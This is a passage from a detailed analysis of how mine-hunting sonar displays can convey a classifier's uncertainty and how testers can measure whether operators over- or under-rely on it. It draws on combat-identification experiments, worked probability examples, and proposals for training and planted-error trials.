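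Narrowing the class further, to men in fields during the harvest, might leave only six earlier cases, too few for a reliable estimate. A practical compromise is to use the narrowest class that has enough verified cases, and to define it before anyone knows how the current case turned out. Otherwise, an investigator reviewing a mistake could choose the night-time groups to make the soldier's decision look reasonable, or the daytime groups to make it look reckless.

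## Showing the uncertainty to the operator

In this channel, the half-buried object's score of 0.9 corresponds to an 8.3 percent chance that it is a mine, and the operator has to learn this from a screen. A screen that showed only the word "mine" would make the object seem certain to be one. Showing "8 percent" might make it seem safe to skip, although at the costs assumed earlier, any contact with more than a 1 percent chance of being a mine is worth inspecting.

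### Seven ways to show the same contact

The last column is a judgment based on how much there is to read.

| Format | On the screen | What it reveals | What it hides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | Mine-like | The label | How doubtful the label is | Shortest |
| Class and number | Mine-like, 8% | How probable a mine is | Why it isn't higher or lower | Short |
| Frequency | 8 in 100 such contacts are mines | The same, as a count | Which contacts count as "such" | Slightly longer |
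| Verbal grade | Mine possible | A rough ranking | The number behind the word | Short |
| Range | 4 to 16% | How firm the estimate is | Where the doubt comes from | Longer |
| Alternative classes | Mine 8%, more likely an oil drum | What else it could be | Anything missing from the list | Longer with each class |
| Abstention | No class, image too poor | That a person must decide | Which way the evidence leaned | Short to read, long to resolve |

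A display that shows only a class needs a rule for choosing it, but showing the most probable class fails when mines are rare. In the earlier example, only 9 of the 108 flagged contacts were mines, so this rule would label all 108 harmless. The label therefore has to depend on whether the probability of a mine reaches the threshold for action, and "inspect" would describe the contacts that reach it better than "mine".

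*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) cites earlier research in which counts such as "1 out of 10" conveyed uncertainty better than percentages, especially to people less comfortable with numbers. But the total must be large enough to show the probabilities that matter to the decision. On a row of ten dots, 8.3 percent rounds up to one dot, while the 3.4 percent for a flagged contact in seagrass rounds down to none, even though it is above the threshold for inspection.

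Words are quick to read, but one operator may take "possible" to mean 5 percent and another may take it to mean 40 percent. A navy could publish a scale that defines "possible" as 1 to 20 percent, but contacts at 2 and 19 percent would then get the same label, which matters if the crew can inspect only some of them.

A range for the probability can come from uncertainty about how common mines are. Suppose intelligence staff think that between 0.5 and 2 percent of contacts in the channel are mines. The probability that a flagged contact is a mine then lies between about 4 and 16 percent. The crew should inspect the contact at either end of that range, but if the lower end fell below 1 percent, better intelligence could change that decision.

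A single probability also doesn't show the operator why the evidence is weak. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) lists four problems in combining reports about a target. The evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to another object nearby, the sources may contradict each other, or the object may be of a kind nobody has listed. For example, if the sonar result points to a mine and the camera image to a drum, the crew should check whether both sensors recorded the same object. When the classifier abstains, it should display the reason so that the crew knows what to check.

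### The classifier's record and this contact

A test report shows how often a classifier is right overall, which is different from how uncertain any one result is. If the screen shows the same 8 percent figure beside all 108 flagged contacts, the operator knows that flags in this channel deserve inspection but not which ones to doubt most.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of information in an experiment with 272 people. The US Army Research Office sponsored the experiment, but the task was civilian. Participants judged from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they made 40 judgments for a bonus and learned after each one whether they had been right.

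One group worked alone. The other four saw the answer of a program that was right 80 percent of the time, with different amounts of information about it:

| Information | Average score |
|---|---|
| No program | 78.0% |
| The program's answer only | 79.0% |
| Answer, and advance notice that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Answer, with a confidence figure for each case | 82.5% |
| Answer, with overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

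Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, and the gain was less than two correct answers out of 40. The researchers randomly assigned people to the four aided groups but recruited the unaided group separately, so comparisons among the aided groups are more reliable than comparisons with the unaided group.

Telling people the 80 percent figure in advance made the odds that they would follow the program about 31 percent higher than when they saw only its answer, but hardly improved their scores. That makes sense, because the figure gave them no reason to accept one answer and reject another.

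The confidence figure helped people reject some of the program's wrong answers but led them to accept others. The researchers had picked the program's eight wrong answers so that four came with low confidence and four with high confidence. Seeing the figure cut the odds of following the low-confidence errors by about 39 percent, but it nearly tripled the odds of following the high-confidence ones. Seeing the program's accuracy on similar cases had the same two effects. It seemed to mislead people slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance.

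The classifier in the test-range example was badly overconfident among rocks, so a mine-hunting crew working there could face high-confidence errors. A screen that displayed "42 of 80 contacts with this score among rocks were mines" would show the operator how often similar contacts had turned out to be mines. That record would apply to the channel only if the share of mines there matched the test range or somebody had corrected for the difference.

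### Soldiers with a bar or ten dots

Gardony, Whitig and Okano tested two displays with 36 active-duty soldiers, who had to decide whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy. The researchers excluded four soldiers because of discomfort, very poor performance or incomplete data. They also discarded 16 blocks of trials in which eye tracking suggested drowsiness, which removed three more soldiers and left 29.

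In a virtual street, a soldier walked briskly towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away. Camouflage showed which side the soldier was on. It was a pure friendly pattern, a pure enemy pattern, or a blend of the two, split 65 to 35 or 51 to 49. Participants also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian. They earned points, and to encourage quick answers, there was a small chance that the trial would end early with an enemy soldier shooting first.

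Each soldier did three blocks of trials. In one, a plain box surrounded the figure. In another, a bar above the box filled as the estimated threat rose from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". In the third, ten dots showed the same estimate in steps of 10 percent. A program simulated the estimate and updated it ten times a second. The estimate became more accurate and varied less as the figure came closer, so the soldiers could see the uncertainty in how much the bar or dots moved.

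The soldiers misjudged 48 percent of the figures with the 51-to-49 blend, which is close to guessing. They misjudged 30 percent of those with the 65-to-35 blend and 27 percent of those in pure patterns. They also misjudged 40 percent of the figures that started far away and 30 percent of those that started near. Gardony and colleagues found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, although they had predicted that both would improve accuracy and that the dots would do best.

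The displays did seem to affect one group of decisions. These are the estimated error rates for figures in pure patterns:

| Starting distance and display | "Enemy" calls that were wrong | "Friendly" calls that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near, box | 10% | 34% |
| Near, bar | 10% | 27% |
| Near, dots | 5% | 28% |
| Far, box | 18% | 38% |
| Far, bar | 39% | 39% |
| Far, dots | 33% | 37% |

With the plain box, the soldiers were cautious about calling a figure an enemy, and they were right more often when they did. The researchers attribute this caution to training to avoid firing on their own side. For distant figures, the caution disappeared with both the bar and the dots, and about a third or more of the figures the soldiers called enemies were friends.

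The table's 39 percent figure for wrong "enemy" calls with the bar falls outside the interval the paper prints for it, 1 to 22 percent. The interval is probably the mistake, because it is identical to the one for the plain box at close range, and because the paper's separate comparison of "enemy" and "friendly" calls with the bar shows no difference.

Even without that error, the evidence that the displays removed the caution is weak. For distant figures with the plain box, the gap between the two kinds of call was 19 points, with an interval that just includes zero. The paper gives no interval for the change from one display to another. A rough calculation from the printed figures, which treats the estimates as independent, gives a range for the bar's effect from slightly below zero to about 45 points.

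Gardony and colleagues interpret the result to mean that soldiers trusted their own eyes when they could see the figure well and relied on the display when they could not. If so, soldiers relied on the display when it was least accurate, because the simulated estimate improved only as the figure approached. Soldiers took 3.3 seconds to answer on average. A brisk walker covers about six metres in that time, so many soldiers probably answered before the estimate had improved much.

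The study can't show whether reading the bar or dots took extra time. A coding error delayed the distant figures by about a second, and the researchers left response times out of the analysis.

### Blurred icons, labels and submarine positions

Designers can also show uncertainty in the symbol for a contact. *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (2002) tested degraded or blended icons for radar contacts that might be hostile or friendly. Participants could sort and rank five sets of icons by uncertainty. In a second experiment, they identified contacts on a simulated radar screen with degraded icons alone, degraded icons plus probabilities, or ordinary icons plus probabilities. People who saw only the degraded icons did better on some measures and equally well on the others.

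That result is good for quick decisions between two classes, but less useful to a mine-hunting crew with a threshold of 1 percent, because nobody can read 1 percent from a blur. On a sonar screen, the operator might also mistake a blurred symbol for a blurred image. Gardony and colleagues put their bar above the box partly because changing the box could make it harder to see.

Probabilities that matter should stay in view. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) compared two map displays for contacts found by target-recognition software. One kept a probability label beside each contact, and the other showed a dot that revealed the probability when the user moved a pointer over it. Users understood the situation better with the labels, which ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities. The study tested only these two designs,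 with few users. A map of our channel with 108 permanent labels might be unreadable, so the crew might label only the contacts next in line for a decision.

A submarine's passive sonar does not directly measure another ship's course, speed or distance, so software has to estimate them. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways to show submariners how uncertain these estimates are: a table of possible solutions and an area on a graphic display.

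*Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information* (Kirschenbaum and Arruda, 1994) compared a graphic with a verbal description of uncertainty in eight simulated submarine scenarios. The graphic led to better estimates of distance only when the ocean was noisy, which made uncertainty high, and the software had modelled the conditions properly. It made no reliable difference to people's confidence. For the half-buried object, an outline on the map would be a suitable way to show where it might lie, but not whether it is a mine, because that is not a spatial question.

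### When a displayed confidence can help

Confidence can guide an operator only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this metacognitive sensitivity. The abstention curves tested the same ability to rank cases by uncertainty. It can be measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is 0.5 if confidence is useless for telling them apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

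Correcting the calibration doesn't necessarily help. For example, temperature scaling of a two-class classifier changes the confidence scores but not their order. Li and Steyvers write that better separation typically requires changing the model or its training.

Bayes' rule shows how the classifier's overall record and its confidence in one case fit together:

odds that this answer is right = odds from overall accuracy × (how often right answers get this confidence / how often wrong answers do)

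Suppose a program is right 66 percent of the time, which gives odds of about 1.9 to 1. If a certain confidence level is four times as common among its right answers as among its wrong ones, those odds quadruple, and an answer with that confidence is right 89 percent of the time. If the level is four times as common among wrong answers, the answer is right only 33 percent of the time, and a person who is right 55 percent of the time should use their own judgment. If the level is equally common among both, the answer is still right 66 percent of the time, so the confidence adds no information.

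Li and Steyvers tested the effect on 110 people recruited online. Participants watched dots in four colours fall for three seconds and chose the most common colour. They then saw an AI program's answer and confidence and could change their minds. After each of the 100 trials, they learned the right answer. Each person worked with one of five versions of the program:

| Program's accuracy | How well confidence separated right from wrong | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
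|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The first four programs were equally accurate, yet people's final accuracy differed by 11 points depending on which one they used. People did better with the fifth program, which was less accurate, than with three of the first four. A navy that chose between two classifiers on accuracy alone could therefore pick the one that helps its operators less.

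Simple arithmetic accounts for most of this. If the program's confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, a person who is less accurate than the program does best by following it every time, which gets 66 percent right. If the confidence separates them perfectly, people can follow the program whenever it is right and decide for themselves on the other 34 percent. Getting about 53 percent of those right adds 18 points, for a total of 84 percent. The same calculation gives 81 percent for the program that is right 55 percent of the time. The participants came close to these limits.

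The conditions were favourable because participants found out the answer every time, so they could learn how far to trust the confidence figure. A mine-hunting crew learns the truth only about the contacts it inspects. The experiment also counted every mistake equally. In our channel, the classifier made 100 errors, of which 99 were false alarms and one was a missed mine. Its confidence could distinguish right from wrong answers very well on average and still be high for the missed mine. Testers should therefore check separately whether confidence is lower for missed mines than for harmless objects the classifier left unflagged.

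### How much to put on the screen

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, offer a model for choosing what to show. They wrote it mainly for robots and other autonomous systems, and it has three levels:

- Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them.
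- Level 3 covers the predicted outcome, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

For the half-buried object, level 1 might show "mine-like, inspect", level 2 the shadow and the burial, and level 3 what another look would probably achieve. The model attaches uncertainty to predictions about the future, but a classifier display also needs to show uncertainty about what the object is, which is the crew's main doubt.

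Chen and colleagues do not expect every operator to need all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough. They also expect workload to rise with the amount of information, though the software can reduce it by doing some of the calculation. To avoid overwhelming the operator, they recommend simple, integrated graphics. In support they cite, among other studies, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), who studied ways to display the reliability of a combat-identification system.

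Greater transparency should sometimes reduce trust. As Chen and colleagues point out, an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. A designer who judges a display by how much operators say they trust the classifier could therefore reject the version that shows the classifier's reliability more accurately.

Explanations that suit an analyst at a desk may not suit a soldier. In *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026) make this argument about headsets that overlay information on the wearer's view. They write that common approaches to trust and explanation often rely on qualitative assessments or offline explanations, which fit poorly with urgent physical work. A mine-hunting operator usually has time for a few lines of text.

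### A display for the half-buried contact

A display for our example could have four lines:

| Line | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Class | Mine-like object, partly buried |
| Probability here | About 8 in 100 contacts like this in this channel are mines (range 4 to 16) |
| Main source of doubt | Sand hides the lower half; only one view, from the north |
| What would change it | A camera or diver could identify it. After a second sonar pass: 14 to 45 in 100 if flagged again, 1 to 2 in 100 if not |

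The last line gives ranges because of the earlier doubt about whether a second look would repeat the first look's false alarms. Even without a second flag, the probability stays at or above the commander's 1 percent threshold, so another sonar pass could change the contact's place in the queue but could not justify skipping it. An operator who saw only "8 percent, uncertain" might order the extra pass believing it could determine whether to skip the contact.

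The system should keep the raw score of 0.9 in the record but not show it on this screen, because an operator who sees both figures may believe the larger one. If space is short, the first two lines should stay visible and the others can appear when the operator selects the contact.

The third line depends on what the software can measure. The software can report a single view from the north because the vehicle logs its track. It can report burial only if developers have built and tested a way to detect it. Otherwise the line should read "cause of doubt unknown", since a plausible but invented reason could lead the crew to look for the wrong evidence.

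The second line also needs error rates from a similar seabed. If the object lies among boulders and nobody has tested the classifier on that kind of seabed, the screen should show "no tested probability for this seabed", because a figure of 8 in 100 would look just as exact there as it does on sand.

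## Checking how far operators rely on the classifier

Even when the screen shows that 8 in 100 such contacts are mines, an operator may treat every flag as a mine or ignore them all. To find out, testers have to observe operators' decisions on contacts whose identity the testers already know, because asking operators how much they trust the classifier doesn't reveal how they act on its flags.

Appropriate reliance means following the classifier when the available evidence makes that the best decision, and departing from it when other evidence is stronger. Automation bias is following the classifier despite available evidence that it is wrong. The opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgment. Researchers who study combat systems often call these two mistakes misuse and disuse, respectively.

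Military operators sometimes reject reliable automation. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021) describes US Army operators who reject the Shadow drone's highly reliable automatic landing and land it by hand, which requires a long checklist and leaves more room for error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result.

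### Equal agreement, unequal results

Suppose two operators each review the same 100 contacts, and the classifier is right about 80 of them:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the classifier was right (80 contacts) | 64 | 78 |
| Agreed when the classifier was wrong (20 contacts) | 16 | 2 |
| Agreed in total | 80 | 80 |
| Final answers that were right | 68 | 96 |

Both operators agreed with the classifier 80 times. Operator A agreed with four-fifths of its right answers and four-fifths of its wrong ones, and did worse than the classifier would have done alone. Operator B caught 18 of the classifier's 20 mistakes. A navy that recorded only the overall agreement rate would think the two operators were equally good.

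An operator who agrees with the classifier may not be relying on it, because they might have made some of the same mistakes alone. One way to measure reliance is to have operators record their own answer, show them the classifier's, and count how often they change their minds. However, people who have committed to an answer may defend it. The alternative is to give similar images to operators with and without the classifier and compare their errors.

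Testers also need to count missed mines separately from false alarms. In the earlier channel example, the classifier raised 99 false alarms and missed one mine. An operator who rejected every false alarm but never looked at an unflagged contact would catch 99 percent of the errors and still leave the mine in place.

Acting on a false alarm is not always a mistake either. At the commander's 1 percent threshold, inspecting every flagged contact is a good decision even though most turn out to be harmless. An operator would show automation bias by sending a diver after a camera had already shown that the contact was an oil drum. A fair test of automation bias therefore uses contacts where the operator has the evidence to see that the classifier is wrong.

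### How far the operator's threshold moves

An operator who sees a vague shape has a threshold too, which is how mine-like the shape must look before they call it a mine. Advice can shift that threshold without making the operator any better at telling mines from rocks. Testers can separate the two effects with signal detection theory, which uses two rates, the share of mines the operator calls mines and the share of rocks the operator calls mines:

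ability = *z*(mines called mines) − *z*(rocks called mines)

threshold = −½ × [*z*(mines called mines) + *z*(rocks called mines)]

The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so *z* of 50 percent is 0 and *z* of 84 percent is about 1. Here are invented results for one operator:

| | Mines called mines | Rocks called mines | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 69% | 31% | 0 |
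| Classifier flags the contact | 84% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 50% | 16% | +0.5 |

The ability is 1 in every row. A flag only makes the operator more willing to say "mine", and the absence of a flag makes them less willing.

Under the same theory, the best shift is the natural logarithm of the classifier's likelihood ratio, divided by the operator's ability. A flag from our classifier has a likelihood ratio of 9, so the threshold should move by 2.2. This operator moved it by 0.5, less than a quarter of that. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research had suggested that people typically shift in the direction the aid advises, but not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley likewise report in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* that people working with an aid that is right 93 percent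 of the time fall short of the statistical ideal.

That ideal assumes the operator and the classifier err independently. If both work from the same blurred image, a rock that fools one is likely to fool the other, and the right shift is smaller than 2.2. Testers should measure how much their errors overlap before they criticise an operator for shifting too little.

Thresholds also move when no aid gives advice. *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) varied the appearance and behaviour of friendly and enemy figures in a simulated infantry task. Participants remained equally good at telling them apart, but they raised their threshold for shooting considerably when the friendly figures became less predictable and lowered it slightly when the enemies did. A mine-hunting crew that has just heard of a new type of mine may shift its threshold in the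 same way, so testers need to measure the threshold without the classifier under similar conditions.

### Students, slides and live fire

*Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2001) directly compared the two mistakes in an early experiment. In it, 91 college students viewed 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and had to say whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. Some worked alone, and others had an aid that was correct about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time.

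Misuse was more common than disuse regardless of the aid's reliability, with average rates of 27 and 13 percent. These rates probably mean that students gave the wrong answer on 27 percent of the slides the aid got wrong and on 13 percent of those it got right. The difference was far too large to be due to chance. However, students would have made some of those errors without the aid, because a well-camouflaged soldier is hard to see.

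Misuse can have a higher rate than disuse and still cause fewer errors if the aid is rarely wrong. An aid that is 90 percent reliable is wrong on about 23 of the 226 slides and right on 203. If the average rates applied to it, a student would make about 6 errors when the aid was wrong and 26 when it was right. With the 60 percent aid, the figures would be about 24 and 18. A navy with a good classifier might therefore make more errors through disuse than through misuse, although accepting one wrong classification could matter more than all the other errors.

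Dzindolet and colleagues called for tests in more realistic and stressful conditions. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) describes one such test for the US Army Research Laboratory. Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Each run had five friendly and ten enemy targets, distinguishable only by their camouflage. Each target stayed up for three or four seconds. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light.

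In some runs, the soldiers could press a switch on the rifle and hear either "friend" or "unknown". This imitated a system in which friendly soldiers carry a transponder that answers a coded signal. The perfect version recognised all five friends. The "60 percent" version recognised three and returned "unknown" for the other two, as a real system might if a transponder had a flat battery. Before each run, Kogler told the soldiers which version they had.

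The table shows how many friendly targets the soldiers engaged out of 60 in each condition, added up from Kogler's raw data:

| Light let through | No aid | 60% aid | Perfect aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 |

Even the imperfect aid cut the number of friends the soldiers engaged by about half or more. It had no clear drawback, since they missed about one enemy in ten with or without it. They also fired their first shot just as quickly, after 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 without, even though using the switch took 1.9 seconds.

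Kogler attributes the rise in friends engaged in poor light, from 9 to 17, partly to over-reliance, but the raw data suggest that most of it came from soldiers being unable to see the camouflage. No soldier engaged more than two friends in any run with the 60 percent aid, which is what would happen if they always held their fire on hearing "friend". All the mistakes would then be among the 24 friends at each light level that the aid failed to recognise. The soldiers engaged 38, 50 and 71 percent of these as the light got worse, compared with 33, 37 and 68 percent of all friends without any aid. So "unknown" made them only a little readier to shoot.

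A small increase was even reasonable. The odds that a target was an enemy were 2 to 1 before an operator used the switch and 5 to 1 after the 60 percent aid answered "unknown", because it gave that answer for ten enemies and two friends. Kogler's 60 percent is also not comparable with Dzindolet's, because Kogler's aid gave a misleading answer for only two targets in 15, and its "friend" was never wrong.

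After each run, the soldiers estimated how much they had relied on their eyes. In the dimmest light with the 60 percent aid, their average estimate was 23 percent, which left 77 percent for the aid. Their shooting suggests that they accepted "friend", which they were right to rely on completely, and otherwise did about as well as their eyesight allowed. An investigator who had only the survey might conclude instead that they had largely stopped looking.

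### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Kogler's soldiers all knew how reliable their aid was, so his study can't show what difference knowing this made. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this with 24 people in a simulated combat task. They varied the aid's reliability, told only half the participants what it was, and measured reliance by the shift in each person's threshold. The informed participants adjusted their thresholds more appropriately to the aid's reliability than the others did.

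Hollands, a researcher at Canada's defence research agency, later described related work in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*. Soldiers learned beforehand how reliable an automatic targeting aid was and how likely it was to detect a soldier rather than a civilian. They detected targets much better with the aid than without it, but those who knew it was biased toward one answer tended to favour that answer too. The article gives no figures. A crew that learns its classifier tends to mistake drums for mines should discount its mine calls, but Hollands's description suggests that people may give those calls more weight instead.

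Operators may not work out a classifier's reliability for themselves. Wilson and colleagues assigned 22 Army drone operators to a simulated target-identification system that was either 90 or 70 percent accurate. The less accurate version raised false alerts 30 percent of the time, and the operators had to verify each one. Even so, the two groups trusted the system about equally. With about 11 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

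Fatigue seemed to affect trust. The most tired operators trusted the accurate system more, and the inaccurate one less, than less tired operators did. But dividing 22 people by system and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in each group on average, so the result should be tested again before anyone uses it to plan watches.

Telling our crew that the classifier is "90 percent accurate" would not be enough. The operators need its record for flagged and unflagged contacts separately, and for each kind of seabed. An operator who knew only its average on the test range would rely on high scores too little over sand and too much among rocks.

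### Cadets compared with civilians

The largest of these comparisons involves future officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the public sample had attended university and was 25 or younger.

Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then saw advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

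The main results concern the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Coded as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, the cadets' estimated odds of following wrong advice were about 61 percent lower (95 percent interval, 19 to 81 percent).

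The study provides little evidence about algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues treat the last row, in which both groups appear equally averse to good advice, as evidence against their prediction that cadets would be less averse, but the counts don't support this. The 516 rounds match the total number of easy rounds in which cadets had AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with them. About half of the advice was right, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct answers. The 229 much more likely include cadets who had nothing to change because they already had the right answer and the AI confirmed it.

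The same way of counting probably understates how much less prone the cadets were to automation bias than the public. Only a participant who started with the right answer could switch to the AI's wrong one. The cadets scored 77 percent during practice and the public 52 percent, so the cadets probably had more opportunities to be misled.

But the practice scores could also explain the difference. With two possible answers, 52 percent is about what someone would score by guessing, and someone who is guessing has more reason to accept advice than someone who can recognise the aircraft. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of ability. The groups also differed in nationality and, because the surveys were three years apart, in their exposure to AI tools such as chatbots.

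The cadets did better than the public, but military training may not be the reason, because people were not assigned to it at random. Kahn and colleagues say that the cause is beyond the scope of their paper. One result fits the idea that cadets learn to ask how well a system has been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was "extensively tested" and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while the public's rates were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. This contrast deserves more weight than the exact rates, because the paper's summary tables put overall switching about twice as high as its text does.

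Both groups changed their answers about as often in response to a human analyst as to the AI. Some of what the study calls automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice, which would remain if a second operator replaced the classifier.

Comparisons of soldiers with students often can't separate the effects of training from those of age or experience. *Leading the Convoy* compares 29 members of US special operations forces with 126 undergraduates. Both groups had to choose a convoy route when a human adviser and an automated one disagreed. The soldiers were 38 years old on average and the students 19, so age or experience, rather than military training in decision aids, could explain a difference between them. A better test would randomly assign some cadets to take a course on decision aids before the experiment and the rest to take it afterwards.

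### What carries over to a crew at sea

None of these experiments tested trained mine-hunters on sonar images, and few published studies measure how sonar operators respond to a classifier's mistakes. The submarine experiments described earlier used suitable participants but tested displays of distance and course, so they don't show whether a submariner would accept a wrong classification of a vessel.

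Experiments that show slides to students can still reveal that a mistake is possible. If people with time to look follow an aid against the evidence on the screen, crews may well do the same. Experiments can also isolate a cause, as Wang and colleagues did by telling only half of their participants how reliable the aid was. But they can't establish how often a particular crew will make the mistake, because too many other conditions differ in the field.

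A mine-hunting crew should be better at catching errors than Kogler's participants were, because it has more skill and often more time. A trained operator knows what a lobster pot looks like and can disagree with the classifier for a good reason, whereas most students have never looked for a camouflaged soldier. The crew can often study an image for minutes, while Kogler's targets disappeared within four seconds.

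The rarity of targets has the opposite effect. In Kogler's runs two targets in three were enemies, and in the cadet study about half of the advice was wrong. But in our channel, only one of the 892 contacts the classifier left unflagged was a mine. An operator who stopped examining unflagged contacts would be right about the other 891, and nothing in ordinary work would reveal the habit until a ship hit the mine. Lyell and Coiera's (2016) systematic review, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

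It is hard to say whether high stakes would make operators rely on the classifier more or less. Fear of losing a ship may make an operator check more carefully. But *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (Greitzer and Andrews, 2008) lists stress, lack of sleep and emotion among the main contributors to past friendly-fire incidents. Laboratory experiments with students don't reproduce pressures such as a captain waiting for the channel to open. Kogler explained to his soldiers the consequences of shooting a friend and had them fire live ammunition, but the friendly targets were made of foam and aluminium.

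A navy can reduce these doubts by running the experiment itself, with its own operators, recorded images from its own sonar and a realistic proportion of mines. The experiment should include some sessions at the end of a long watch.

### Practice with known errors

Operators can learn where the classifier fails by working through examples. Instructors could use the 80 test-range contacts that lay among rocks and scored 0.9, of which 42 were mines and 38 were not. Trainees would classify each contact, see the classifier's answer, and then learn what the diver found. They could learn that a flat rock seen from the north casts a shadow like a mine's, which is more useful at sea than a general warning that the software makes mistakes.

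Wilson and colleagues cite research suggesting that people lose trust in an aid when it fails on a target they find easy. A practice set full of obvious errors could therefore teach operators to ignore the classifier, even where it does better than they do. Practice needs a higher error rate than real surveys, or it would take too long, so instructors should tell operators the true rate. They should also include correct answers that look wrong to a person.

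The evidence for this kind of practice is indirect. Wang and colleagues showed that information about a system's reliability improves how people rely on it, and the cadets responded to a description of how well the adviser had been tested. Neither study compared a group trained on known errors with another group. Greitzer and Andrews argue that training in combat identification should counter the effect of expectations as well as build skill, but their paper is a research agenda and reports no trial.

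### Feedback on what the contact was

Operators can't adjust their reliance if they never learn whether they or the classifier was right. But everyone in the experiments by Li and Steyvers and by Behzad and colleagues received feedback after each decision, so neither experiment measured how much the feedback affected reliance.

A crew at sea that inspects only flagged contacts will discover 99 false alarms and no missed mines, and may conclude that the classifier's only fault is flagging too many contacts. A navy needs to inspect random unflagged contacts to estimate the base rate, and these inspections would also correct the crew's impression, though slowly. With one mine among 892 unflagged contacts, 50 random inspections would have about a 6 percent chance of finding it. Recorded surveys from test ranges, where the identity of every contact is known, can show crews the mines that the classifier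 misses.

To make the feedback useful, the system should store the operator's own answer before the classifier's result appears, at least for a sample of contacts. Without that first answer, the log won't show whether the operator checked and agreed or just clicked "accept". The system should also store the final decision and what the inspection found. A monthly summary could then show each operator how often changing their answer had helped or hurt.

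### Trials with planted mistakes

Periodic trials can test how far operators rely on the classifier, which is hard to see in ordinary work. Instructors insert recorded contacts of known identity into a review session and give some of them a wrong classification. The errors should include mines labelled harmless as well as rocks labelled as mines, and each image should contain enough evidence for a competent operator to notice the error. The crew should know that such trials happen but not which contacts are planted.

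The planted contacts must stay out of live operations. A false "harmless" label on the chart of a real channel could endanger a ship, and a false "mine" label could send a diver down unnecessarily. Replaying an old survey at a separate workstation avoids both risks and keeps the invented contacts out of the records used to estimate the base rate.

Lyell and Coiera's finding gives some support for planting mistakes, because people who had seen an aid's accuracy vary followed fewer of its errors. But an aid whose accuracy varies naturally differs from one that instructors have deliberately made wrong. If planted errors are too common, operators may start rejecting correct classifications. Testers should also track how often operators agree with correct classifications, and space the trials further apart if that agreement drops.

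Testers can learn little about one person from a single trial. An operator who follows two planted mistakes out of 20 has an observed rate of 10 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 32 percent. To distinguish reliably between rates like the cadets' 8 percent and the public's 18 percent, testers would need roughly 180 planted mistakes in each group. Results should therefore guide training for whole crews before anyone uses them to rank individuals. Testers also need to know whether an operator had the time and authority to reject the classification, because someone who had neither may look biased when they were only following orders.

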